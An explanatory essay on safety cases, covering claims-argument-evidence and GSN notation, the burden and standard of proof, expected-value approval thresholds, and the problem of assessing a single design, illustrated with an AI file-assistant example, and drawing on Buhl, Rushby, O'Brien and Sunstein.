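# Safety cases and the burden of proof when only one design is evaluated

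## What is a safety case, and who has to prove what?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by test results and other evidence, for believing that a particular system will be safe enough when people use it for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases to get permission to build or run them. The UK armed forces ask for one with every piece of equipment they buy, and governments and developers have recently adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer usually writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or a board of directors decides whether the system may go ahead.

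A safety case normally covers one design. The assessor asks whether that design is acceptable, not whether the developer could have built a safer one. Even buyers with several candidates tend to assess each one separately. Under ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, a team weighing several options starts a generic safety case, develops it for each option, and closes the file on any option that drops out. That provision contains no instruction to compare the files.

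*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is what must hold for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments are the reasons for thinking the objective is met, usually a large claim broken into smaller ones. The evidence is whatever supports the smallest claims, such as test results, expert reviews and analyses of the design. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case is valid.

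The objective of a safety case has to be an outcome rather than a process, because a developer can use the best available tests and still produce a dangerous system. No engineer can show that a system is perfectly safe, so someone has to choose an acceptance threshold, the level of risk below which the system counts as safe enough. In a sketch for an imaginary AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more.

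Scope matters because safety depends on use. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, point out that nobody can call a component safe or unsafe in isolation; an engineer can claim at most that it meets its specification. The AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore describes who can access the model and how staff monitor for misuse. It also includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in the techniques that users apply to the model. Once improvement has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

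### A small example

Suppose an engineering firm wants to give its 400 employees an AI assistant that answers questions using the files on the company's shared drive. Someone has to argue that this is safe enough.

One way to set out a safety case is claims-argument-evidence, or CAE, which the London consultancy Adelard developed. A claim is a statement that the system has some property. Evidence supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. Bishop and colleagues trace the scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished the facts behind an assertion from the general rule that justifies inferring the assertion from those facts. The "argument" in CAE is that rule, together with the grounds for trusting it.

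The author first defines the scope, which is version 3 of the assistant, with permission to read the shared drive, no connection to e-mail or the web, and employees as its only users. The directors set the objective by accepting a chance of up to 1% a year that the assistant causes a serious incident. They define a serious incident as files disappearing or reaching someone with no right to them. The top claim is therefore that, within this scope, the probability of a serious incident is below 1% a year.

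Nobody can observe that directly, so the author breaks it down. The firm's security staff list the ways in which the assistant could cause an incident and find three. It could alter or delete files. It could show an employee the contents of a file that is closed to that employee. Or it could pass material out of the firm, perhaps because a document contains hidden instructions that the assistant follows. Each becomes a smaller claim with its own support:

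- The assistant cannot alter or delete files. It works through an account that the operating system bars from writing, so nothing the model produces can change a file. The evidence is the account's settings and a log of attempted writes, all of which failed.
- The assistant shows no employee the contents of a file which that employee could not open unaided. Its search runs with the employee's own permissions, so closed files never reach the model. The evidence is a review of the search code and 5,000 test questions from restricted accounts, none of which produced a leak.
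- The assistant cannot send material out of the firm. Its server has no route to the outside. The evidence is the firewall configuration and a trial with 200 documents in which testers had planted hostile instructions.

Bishop and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument. Deterministic arguments apply fixed rules and conclude that a claim is true or false, probabilistic arguments produce a number, and qualitative arguments rely on something only indirectly connected with safety, such as staff skills. Other things being equal, they prefer them in that order. The example shows why. If each employee asks one question per working day, the firm will generate about 100,000 questions a year, and 5,000 clean answers could not by themselves rule out dozens of leaks among them, so the second claim depends on the argument about permissions, and the test questions are a check on it.

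Writing the case out like this lets a reader find a gap in it. Suppose that years ago someone left the payroll folder open to all staff, and nobody noticed because nobody looked there. The assistant will now find that folder for anyone who asks what a colleague earns. The three smaller claims are still true, but the top claim is false. The case also needs the premise that the permissions on the drive match what each employee is entitled to see. Either the firm audits its folders and adds the result as evidence, or the author states that the case assumes this premise.

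Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, turns the same content into a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a product of the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, gives every element a shape and a rule of grammar. Goals are full sentences, because they assert something. Solutions, the GSN term for items of evidence, are noun phrases, because a test report asserts nothing until someone uses it in an argument. The assistant's case would look like this:

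| Element | Shape | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The probability of a serious incident is below 1% a year | Top of the diagram |
| Context | Rounded box | Version 3; read-only access to the shared drive; employees only; no e-mail or web | Goal 1 |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over each identified way of causing an incident | Goal 1 |
| Assumption 1 | Oval marked "A" | The security staff have found every credible way of causing an incident | Strategy |
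| Assumption 2 | Oval marked "A" | Permissions on the drive match what each employee is entitled to see | Strategy |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The assistant cannot alter or delete files | Strategy |
| Solution 1 | Circle | Account settings and log of failed writes | Goal 2 |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle | The assistant shows no employee a file that the employee could not open | Strategy |
| Solution 2 | Circle | Code review and report on 5,000 test questions | Goal 3 |
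| Goal 4 | Rectangle | The assistant cannot send material out of the firm | Strategy |
| Solution 3 | Circle | Firewall configuration and report on planted instructions | Goal 4 |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to contexts and assumptions. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself. An assumption applies to all of the argument below the point where it is attached, so the second assumption in the table covers much of the argument. A small hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not developed that line of argument.

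The two notations differ less than their followers sometimes suggest. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015), a computer scientist at SRI International, finds that the diagrams differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. He sees a larger difference in how people use them: CAE authors write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN authors rely on the diagram's structure to convey it. He objects that GSN lets an author connect a goal to its sub-goals without stating a strategy, so different readers may supply different reasons for the step. He also proposes requiring the smaller claims to entail the larger one, which would confine all doubt to the evidence for the lowest-level claims. The assistant's case fails that test until the premise about permissions is added. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether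 it is feasible in practice.

A tidy diagram is also not evidence of a good argument. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of what an author draws with it. GSN helps because a reviewer can point to a specific assumption and ask who checked it.

### From prescribed tests to arguments

Safety cases developed in British industry. By Rushby's account, nuclear engineers wrote them for reactor designs after the fire at Windscale in 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1974 an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry.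 *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents the method as a response to these three disasters, which is broadly right, although the Robens committee reported before Flixborough and had no recent disaster to prompt it. In January 2005, according to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the Ministry of Defence stopped mandating specific processes and began to ask suppliers for safety cases with explicit arguments.

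Early safety cases were narratives about a design, without an explicit argument. In the late 1970s, British engineers preparing a case for an American type of reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an argument that connected the evidence to the goals. Even then, the argument was often hard to find. Rushby quotes three York researchers who complained in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find it.

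The older approach, still common, is to prescribe what developers must do. A nineteenth-century boiler maker had to test the boiler under water pressure and fit a safety valve. DO-178C, the modern guidelines for airliner software, is less specific about method but still lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Such guidelines specify what evidence the developer must produce but not why that evidence is enough. A developer may use an alternative method if it comes with a rationale showing that it meets the safety objectives, but Rushby notes that this rationale is hard to write because the guidelines don't explicitly justify their own methods.

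A prescriptive rule for the file assistant might be to ask it 5,000 questions from restricted accounts and pass it if nothing leaks. The firm with the open payroll folder would pass. A safety case author who had to explain what the 5,000 questions prove would at least have a chance to notice the gap.

Rules still have advantages. Outsiders can read them, inspectors can apply them uniformly, and developers know in advance what will suffice. Rules also have a good record where technology changes slowly. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty software requirements. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases do better where experts cannot yet say which precautions work, where developers know far more than regulators, and where there are few developers to supervise. They expect most of these conditions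 to hold for frontier AI. The drawbacks they list are that a safety case is a long technical document that may never be public, and that the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgement, which leaves room for inconsistency or favours.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases make anything safer. Rushby reports that accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reform, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group, so we cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of the industry's other changes after Piper Alpha. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, though most practitioners believe in it, and they cite critics who think it gives a false sense of assurance. Rushby worries mainly that safety cases may get too little review. Many experts go over a guideline before an industry adopts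 it, while a custom-made safety case may have no readers beyond its authors and one regulator, which is too few to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

### Four meanings of "burden of proof"

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from law and combines four separate questions: who must produce evidence, who must persuade, how strong the proof must be, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

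In a criminal trial, the burden of production and the burden of persuasion can fall on different sides. In English law, a defendant who pleads self-defence to a murder charge must meet a burden of production by pointing to some evidence of it, or the jury will not consider the plea. Once the defendant has done so, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not self-defence. The prosecution bears this burden of persuasion throughout the trial, while the burden of production can move between the sides.

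The same thing happens in the review of a safety case. The team behind the file assistant has produced its test reports, and a security officer now says that the folder permissions may be wrong. If she must name a folder rather than just raise the possibility, she carries a burden of production, even though the team still has to persuade the directors that the assistant is safe. This requirement can matter a great deal, because finding one badly set folder among thousands takes time and access that she may not have.

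The standard of proof is how strong the proof must be. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt. In safety work, people can easily confuse the standard of proof with the acceptance threshold, which is a limit on risk, because both may be given as percentages. The firm's 1% a year is an acceptance threshold. The directors must decide separately how sure they need to be that the risk is under 1%. A board can set a very strict limit and still be very casual about whether anyone has shown that the system meets it. In their AI sketch, Buhl and colleagues give a number for the limit but set no minimum for the strength of proof. They ask only that developers explain how confident they are in each claim.

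The Ministry of Defence's definition requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but Rushby observes that safety standards give no strong guidance on how to judge those qualities. He attributes this to safety arguments being inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it, and there is no agreed method for grading inductive arguments.

According to Buhl and colleagues, the assessor of a safety case assumes by default that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion and loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Because this default is a rule for handling doubt, the developer can lose even if nobody has found anything wrong with the system.

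There are decent reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has better access to the relevant information, as Buhl and colleagues stress, and creates the risk, as the Robens committee pointed out. But this burden will delay some safe systems and prevent others from ever appearing, especially where safety is hard to demonstrate for reasons unrelated to danger.

The presumption also has an effect only if someone has the power to act on it. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail regimes that Buhl and colleagues describe, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence, so an operator with an unconvincing case gets no licence. They also discuss a lighter arrangement in which AI developers would have to submit safety cases but the regulator could neither penalise them nor restrict deployment. The default would then be approval in practice, even if the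 safety case stated the opposite. They also mention using safety cases after an event to judge whether a developer was negligent. In a lawsuit, the party alleging negligence normally has to prove it, so the burden of proof can differ across the three settings even if the safety case is worded identically.

When safety is in doubt, the decision-maker can also approve a system with limits on its use. The ASEMS guidance allows for cases where a project has to pass a milestone with incomplete safety information. The responsible official may then set such limits, after considering who needs to know about them, how to enforce them and whether they create new hazards. The firm could similarly confine the assistant to the engineering folders until somebody has audited the others.

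### How sure is sure enough?

One way to set the standard of proof is to start from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that the system is safe. Approving a safe system gains an amount B. Approving an unsafe one loses an amount L. Refusing gains nothing and loses nothing. The expected value of approval is then

pB − (1 − p)L

and approval is worthwhile only when this is greater than zero, that is, when pB > (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and so

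p > L / (L + B).

If an unsafe system would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, so that L = 99 and B = 1, the probability of safety must exceed 99%. At 98%, the expected value of approval is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so approval is a bad bet even though the system is almost certainly safe. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". By the same formula, Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer corresponds to a required probability of guilt of 10/11, or about 91%.

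The standard depends only on the ratio of L to B, and rises with it. Engineers apply a rougher version of this principle when they ask for more evidence where failure would be worse. The 1993 edition of the airliner software guidelines set 66 objectives for the most critical software, and 65, 57 and 28 for the next three levels down. Under the formula, the developer of a more dangerous system has to meet a higher standard because a mistaken approval does more harm.

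The derivation is sound as far as it goes, but its main weakness is that it adds up gains and losses as if one person received them all. In the example, the firm gets the benefit of quicker answers, while the employee whose salary becomes common knowledge suffers most of the harm. Suppose a developer keeps the whole benefit, B = 1, but bears only a tenth of the loss, L = 99. It would then set its standard at 9.9/10.9, or about 91%. At a 95% probability of safety, it could honestly expect to gain by going ahead, while the expected result for everyone together is a loss of 4. Even a correct total would not settle whether it is fair to impose the loss on people who had no say and no share in the gain.

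The other hidden issue is who estimates p. With the same stakes, an estimate of 99.5% makes approval worth +0.5, and an estimate of 98.5% makes it worth −0.5. A difference of one percentage point reverses the decision, and it is doubtful that anyone can judge the safety of a complex new system that precisely. Rushby, who is more favorable to probabilistic methods than many in his field, still reports the objection that credible probabilities are very difficult to assess for many items of evidence. The developer is usually best placed to estimate p, but also benefits from a high estimate. A demanding standard of proof therefore gives less protection than it appears to if the party that must meet it also estimates p. In that case, bringing in an independent estimator may matter more than raising the standard from 99% to 99.9%.

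Some of the simplifications are easier to fix. Real systems are not simply safe or unsafe, but L can stand for a range of losses, each with its own probability. A decision-maker can often wait for more evidence or start with a limited trial, and the calculation can include the value of doing so. The assumption that refusal gains nothing is more serious, because it ignores how the firm would search its files without the assistant and the risk of leaks it would still face. Its employees will keep using some other method, and the right standard for the assistant depends partly on how safe that method is.

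## What does an assessment miss when it looks at only one design?

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a system that will serve 100,000 people. The law allows it to cause at most 1 death per 10,000 people a year, or 10 deaths a year. The developer submits design A, which will cause 8. An assessor checks the estimate, finds it sound and approves A.

The developer could have built design B, which does the same job but causes 1 death a year instead of 8. It costs £7 million a year more, so it would prevent seven deaths a year at £1 million each. Each user would pay £70 a year to cut their yearly risk of death from 8 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is worth paying. If the state spends up to £2 million elsewhere to prevent a death, B is good value. If other programmes could prevent a death for £500,000, the same £7 million would save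 14 people instead of seven, and A is the better choice.

The assessor of A made no mistake, since A meets the limit and nothing in its file is false. But the file doesn't include the figure of £1 million per death, because that figure compares two designs and the file covers only one. If the system runs for 30 years, the developer will have traded 210 deaths against £210 million, and no outsider will have examined the trade.

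Assessing B separately would not help much. B also passes, so the regulator would approve both designs, and a buyer who chose the cheaper one would get A. A Ministry of Defence team that develops one safety case per option, as the ASEMS guidance provides, could have the same problem unless someone compares the cases.

A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem either. If the regulator halves the limit to 5 deaths a year, A fails and the developer has to build B, which seems a good result at £1 million per death prevented. But if B cost £700 million a year more, the same limit would force the developer to spend £100 million per death prevented. To set the limit well, the regulator needs to know what the alternatives cost, and an assessment of one design doesn't provide that information.

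A fixed limit can also block an improvement. Suppose the 100,000 people already rely on an old system that kills 40 of them a year, and a developer offers a replacement that would kill 12. The replacement exceeds the limit, so the old system stays in use and 28 more people die each year than would have with the replacement.

### Adding the alternative to the approval formula

The basic approval formula assumed that refusing a system gains nothing and loses nothing. To drop that assumption, let V be the value of whatever happens after a refusal, on the same scale as the benefit B of approving a safe system and the loss L from approving an unsafe one. (B is a quantity here and has nothing to do with design B.) If p is the probability that the system is safe, approval is worthwhile when

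pB − (1 − p)L > V.

Adding L to both sides gives p(L + B) > L + V, and so

p > (L + V) / (L + B).

With L = 99 and B = 1, as before, the required probability of safety moves with V:

| If the decision-maker refuses | V | Required probability of safety | Tolerable chance that the design is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People get a safe alternative, almost as useful | 0.8 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 |
| Nothing is gained or lost | 0 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
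| People keep a harmful status quo | −1 | 98% | 1 in 50 |

The last column shows how much the settings differ for the developer, even though the percentages look close together. With a good alternative available, the developer is allowed only a fifth as much doubt as in the basic case. With a harmful status quo, the developer is allowed twice as much. Approving a design that is 99.5% likely to be safe has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5. That is better than nothing (0) in the basic case and better than the harmful status quo (−1), but worse than the good alternative (0.8). With the same test results, the design should therefore pass in the first two settings and fail in the third. Comparison can make the developer's burden heavier or lighter, so people who call for it because they want stricter control may get looser control instead.

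In two extreme cases, the decision does not depend on proof of safety. If the alternative is worth more than B, the required probability of safety exceeds 100%, because people would be better off with the alternative even if the new design were certainly safe. If the status quo is as bad as the new design's worst outcome, the required probability falls to zero.

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, not a rule from a safety standard. It keeps the basic formula's assumptions that a system is either safe or unsafe and that one person's gain can offset another's loss. It also requires an estimate of V, which introduces two new difficulties.

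V has to describe what will really follow a refusal, not the best thing that could follow. A developer who fails to get approval for A may build B, or may give up and leave everyone with the old system. Let q be the probability that B, the safe alternative, appears, and suppose the harmful old system continues otherwise. Then V = 0.8q − (1 − q) = 1.8q − 1, which is positive only if q is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. If B is less likely than that to appear, the right standard is below 99%, even though B exists on paper.

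The alternative may be unsafe too. O'Reilly (2022), in *Risk Discourse*, a column for occupational health specialists, tells of a woman who needs to cross a stream to gather food. A hydrologist, a physiologist and a meteorologist assure her that the water is shallow, the temperature bearable and the weather settled. She still refuses to wade, because there is a footbridge a few kilometres upstream. The experts had not thought to ask about other ways to cross. But when the woman reaches the bridge, the planks are rotten and she nearly falls in. In the formula, suppose the alternative worth 0.8 has a 0.5% chance of turning out unsafe, with the same loss of 99. Its expected value drops to 0.796 − 0.495, or about 0.3, and the standard for the new design drops from 99.8% to 99.3%, which reverses most of the increase that the alternative had caused.

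### The case for looking at alternatives

Mary O'Brien, an American botanist, spent most of the 1980s as staff scientist for a coalition that campaigned against pesticides. In an essay of 1992–93, she criticized risk assessors for working out how much damage to allow rather than how little is necessary. They might ask, for example, whether fish downstream of a mill can still breed if the mill uses chlorine to whiten its cardboard, but not whether the cardboard has to be white.

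In *Making Better Environmental Decisions*, O'Brien (2000) proposed a replacement called alternatives assessment. The decision-maker lists a range of reasonable options, sets out the harms and benefits of each, including social and economic ones, and gives priority to the least harmful. Johnson (2001), in a review with the same title as the book, singles out the promise of her central claim that "no risk is acceptable if there are better alternatives". He summarises three objections she makes to judging a single option. The scientific objection is that nobody can show that an activity is safe, because nobody can study all its consequences. The moral objection is that officials have no right to accept a risk on behalf of people who disagree. The political objection is that few citizens can follow a numerical risk estimate, while many can suggest another way of doing the job.

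O'Brien's scientific objection came from experience. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Beyond Democratization Of Risk Assessment* (2001), the text of a talk she gave to professional risk analysts, describes her work on a lawsuit about spraying insecticide from aircraft. The government's estimate of the risk from one chemical, carbaryl, had about ten elements, and for each one she found support in the literature for a more cautious figure. For instance, the estimate assumed that skin absorbs 5% of the chemical, but a study on volunteers measured over 70%. If ten numbers are each too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of about a thousand. The judge called her criticism nitpicking, although her side won the case on other grounds.

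In the same talk she describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency treated dacthal, a weedkiller that had reached wells in an onion-growing district of Oregon. The agency's 1982 guidance put the safe level at 500 micrograms per litre, and some wells contained 431. In 1987 the agency raised the level to 3,500, relying on the same 1963 rat study. It now assumed that the person drinking the water was a 70-kilogram adult rather than a 20-kilogram child, and it cut the safety factor from 1,000 to 100. Those two changes alone would have raised the level 35-fold, so the agency must also have made a change that lowered it, which O'Brien doesn't mention. Her main point still holds, because the wells went from nearly failing to passing easily without any new evidence about dacthal.

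A dispute over forest herbicides in the Pacific Northwest convinced her that comparison works. Her coalition's members had won five court rulings against official environmental assessments, and the courts had stopped the Forest Service from spraying in Oregon and Washington. When the service asked the coalition how to stay out of court, the coalition told it to find new risk analysts and to develop a credible option that used as little herbicide as possible, to compare with the others. Two years later the service chose something very close to that option. This is one case, told by a participant on the winning side, and the service was under unusual legal pressure, but it does show that an agency can adopt an option it had not taken seriously once somebody has worked it out in detail.

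Johnson, a research scientist at New Jersey's environmental agency, agrees with O'Brien that looking at several options is usually an improvement, but he doubts that it avoids the faults she finds in risk assessment. Forecasts of an alternative's effects are also uncertain, and people with a stake in the result can manipulate them, perhaps more easily, since a comparison involves more variables and more parties. He also rejects the idea that risk assessment can only handle one option at a time. Many reputable assessors, he says, think its best use is to compare risks. His criticism narrows her central claim but doesn't refute it. The mistake in the two-design example is that nobody asked about B, since a conventional risk assessor could have answered that question.

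O'Brien's claim also depends heavily on the word "better". B is safer and A is cheaper, so the regulator can't choose between them on the basis of her claim alone. Somebody still has to decide whether £70 a year per user is a reasonable price. O'Brien accepts that economic harms belong in the comparison. She makes a good case for putting the question to the decision-maker, but her argument provides little help in answering it.

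In January 1998, O'Brien and 31 other scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners met at the Wingspread conference centre to define the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against serious threats before science has settled the causes. Their statement, given in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public. It also requires an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". The network's *Beyond Trade Offs Making Environmental Choices* says the participants included that requirement because of their long experience with American environmental law, which already obliged federal agencies to consider alternatives.

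If the only rule is that the developer must prove safety, the developer of design A meets it by proving that A will cause fewer than 10 deaths a year. The seven avoidable deaths become relevant only if someone must also look for alternatives.

Kriebel, Tickner and colleagues (2001), in *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Science*, apply both demands to soft plastic toys. Until 1999, many toys for babies to chew contained diisononyl phthalate. It belongs to a family of softening chemicals, several of which harm reproduction in animals. Evidence of harm to humans was weak, and producers pointed to 40 years of use without apparent ill effects. A conventional assessment would have required a long and expensive argument about how much of the chemical a child can safely swallow. The Danish environment agency avoided that argument. It concluded that the chemical should not be in toys because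 children were exposed and especially vulnerable, the chemical was toxic to animals, alternatives existed and the product served no necessary function.

The extended formula shows why this reasoning can work with such weak evidence. If a toy without the chemical is nearly as good as a toy with it, V is close to B, so the required probability of safety is close to 100% and even a slight doubt is enough for a refusal. But the toy maker's substitute must actually be safer. Kriebel and colleagues recommend the approach where "a clearly safer alternative exists", and "clearly" matters because there is also no evidence against a chemical that nobody has studied.

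They also borrow the term "Type III error" for an accurate answer to the wrong problem. Residents ask a scientist whether a nearby power plant is harming their health. The scientist translates this into something he can measure, whether the plant's emissions exceed current standards, and reports that they don't. The residents are dissatisfied, and the scientist may decide that they are against science. An assessor who approves design A may be in a similar position. If the users wanted to know whether anybody could reasonably have made the system safer, showing that A is under the limit doesn't answer their question.

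### The risk of doing nothing

In its strong form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who create a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this rule gives no guidance, because it forbids inaction as well as action. As he writes in *Paralyzing Principle*, "risks are on all sides of social situations". If a regulator refuses the replacement system, which kills 12 people a year, because its developer has not proved it safe, a system that kills 40 stays in place. The strong principle would therefore require the regulator to justify the refusal too.

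Supporters of the principle can reply that Wingspread lists "no action" among the options to examine. On that reading, a regulator can't assume the status quo is harmless. The regulator estimates 40 deaths for the old system and 12 for the new one, and chooses the new one. In her talk to the risk analysts, O'Brien addresses the charge of paralysis by quoting Tom Webster of Boston University, who said that under the precautionary principle humanity would have had to say no to agriculture. She answers that we can't avoid all harm and that the only question is which alternative to choose. She allows that the answer can be an unqualified yes if there are no feasible alternatives.

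This reply resolves the paralysis, since a comparison can always identify an option that is no worse than the rest, but it somewhat weakens the rule about the burden of proof. Suppose the status quo is worth −1 and the new design is safe with a probability of 98.5%. A regulator who requires the developer to reach 99% regardless of the status quo refuses the design. A regulator who treats "no action" as an option like any other approves it, because approval is worth about −0.5, which is better than −1. The Wingspread Statement contains both ideas and doesn't explain which takes priority when they conflict. A defender who uses the comparison to answer Sunstein comes much closer to his view that regulators should consider the risks on every side.

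The burden of proof also depends on what people are already doing. Kriebel and colleagues discuss the ban on mobile phones in aircraft. A study for the US aviation regulator found no evidence that the phones interfered with the controls, but the regulator kept the ban because there was no strong evidence of safety either. Hardly anyone minded, partly because airlines had telephones on board. Kriebel and colleagues then imagine that passengers had been using their mobiles for years when a few unexplained faults occurred. A ban would now impose a measurable loss, and someone would probably demand an estimate of the risk before agreeing to it. The physical danger is the same in both cases, but different people want change and different people bear the burden of proof. If the regulator had to compare banning the phones with allowing them, it would at least have to explain why the order of events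 should matter.

### What people notice when they see one option

Some evidence suggests that people judge the same object differently when they see it alone. In an experiment published in 1996, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

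Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When the students saw the two books together, they could judge the number of entries by comparing the two.

Some buyers may care about a tidy cover, so arguably neither ranking is wrong. An experiment Hsee published in 1998 is harder to dismiss. One dinner set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken. The larger set was better by any standard, since it had seven more usable pieces. Yet people who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger.

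A safety assessor could make a similar mistake. A rate of 8 deaths per 100,000 people a year means little to most readers, whereas a missing signature or a badly organised appendix is obvious. A well-presented case for design A might therefore make a better impression than an untidy case for design B. This is an extrapolation, because Hsee's subjects were making imaginary purchases and had no professional knowledge of dictionaries or crockery. An experienced assessor remembers some other systems and, unlike Hsee's subjects, has a limit to compare the rate with. But knowing that 8 is below a limit of 10 doesn't help the assessor see that 8 is high when another design would cause 1.

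Evidence from real organisations supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Paul Nutt, a management researcher, studied business decisions by interviewing executives who had taken part in them. Chip and Dan Heath report in *Decisive* (2013) that organisations considered more than one alternative in only 29% of a set of 168 decisions he studied. Decisions about whether to do one thing failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% for decisions between two or more options.

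That gap of 20 percentage points is large, but it doesn't establish that extra options cause better decisions. An organisation in a crisis may have time for only one idea and may fail because of the crisis. A powerful boss may push through a bad plan and discourage alternatives, which would explain both the missing options and the failure. The executives also already knew the outcome when they described what had happened. And Nutt studied whether decisions worked for the organisation, not whether anyone came to harm. His results make it plausible that a second option helps, and they show that organisations often don't look for one unless somebody makes them.

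### In defence of assessing one design

The most principled defence of assessing only one design is that meeting the threshold may be all that a developer owes society. A company that sells ladders owes its customers a ladder that meets the standard, not the safest ladder possible. If the public thinks that 8 deaths a year is too many, it can lower the limit. It seems unfair to refuse design A because its developer has also thought of B, but approve the same design from a competitor who never looked for anything better. Such a rule would also reward developers for not looking. However, unlike people buying a ladder, the users of A didn't choose a cheap system over a safe one, and they may never have heard of B. A limit can guarantee them a minimum of protection, but it is harder to claim that they have accepted the remaining risk in return for a saving when no one has told them what the saving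 is.

Alternatives also cost money to develop. In the example, somebody already knows that B would cause 1 death a year and cost £7 million a year more, but an engineering team may have to do years of work to find that out. Suppose society values preventing a death at £2 million. B's safety benefit is then worth £14 million a year. Subtracting the extra cost leaves a net gain of £7 million a year, or £210 million over 30 years, ignoring interest. If a search for such a design costs £20 million, it is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 20/210, or about 1 in 10. The chance may well be lower for a mature technology that many firms have already tried to improve, and it may be much higher for a new one.

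Johnson points out that O'Brien complains at length about businesses that use disputes over risk assessment to delay change, but doesn't notice that a long study of alternatives could also delay protective measures. If the old system kills 40 people a year and A would kill 8, each year spent looking for B would mean 32 more deaths. Since B saves seven lives a year compared with A, it would have to run for more than four and a half years to make up for one year's delay. The regulator could avoid this delay by approving A for a limited period while the search continues, provided that switching to B later is not too expensive.

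Regulators also lack designers' expertise, and they have no workshop or test data of their own. An estimate of 1 death a year for a sketch deserves less trust than an estimate of 8 for a system that engineers have built and tested. A regulator who proposes a design will find it awkward to reject that design later, or to blame the developer if it fails. The Robens committee's principle that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it is a good reason for the regulator to leave design to the developer.

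Johnson adds that regulators often have no choice, because legislation frequently settles which option an agency may consider. Many citizens also want to know whether something is safe, and won't be satisfied to hear that it is the least damaging option available. He also thinks that advocates of alternatives overestimate how much information decision-makers can use. Officials already complain that the results of risk assessments are hard to apply, and a comparison gives them more to absorb.

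These are good reasons not to make a regulator invent design B, or to make every developer search for it without limit, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving B out of the file when the developer already knows about it. The developer has already produced the information and can report it at almost no cost and without delaying anything. The incentive not to look remains a problem, and how serious it is depends on whether the law requires a search. When the developer considers B matters at least as much. Choosing B before the design is fixed costs an extra £7 million a year. After that, which is when many safety cases are written, the developer must also pay to undo the work on A, and by then B may really be too expensive.

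## How does the burden shift to those who doubt the system?

Formally, the developer bears the burden of persuasion until a decision-maker accepts the safety case. In practice, much of that burden can pass to the people who doubt the system. By the time reviewers see the safety case, a long document which concludes that the system is safe, the system is often finished and has a delivery date. Under the formal rule, a reviewer can stop the project by saying "I am not convinced." But the project's managers will ask what is wrong, and a reviewer who can't point to a specific fault will probably lose the argument.

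Pressure and bias explain only part of this. Suppose a reviewer suspects a flaw that would do £100 million of harm, and a change to the design would certainly remove it. If p is the probability that the flaw is real, the change is worth making when

p × £100 million > cost of the change.

While the design is still a drawing, the change costs £1 million, so it is worthwhile if the flaw's probability is above 1%. Once the factory has built the system, the same change costs £20 million, and the probability has to be above 20%. The flaw is as likely and as harmful as before, but the reviewer now has to meet a threshold 20 times as high. The calculation leaves out the money already spent, because it can't be recovered. Managers who count it will require an even higher probability.

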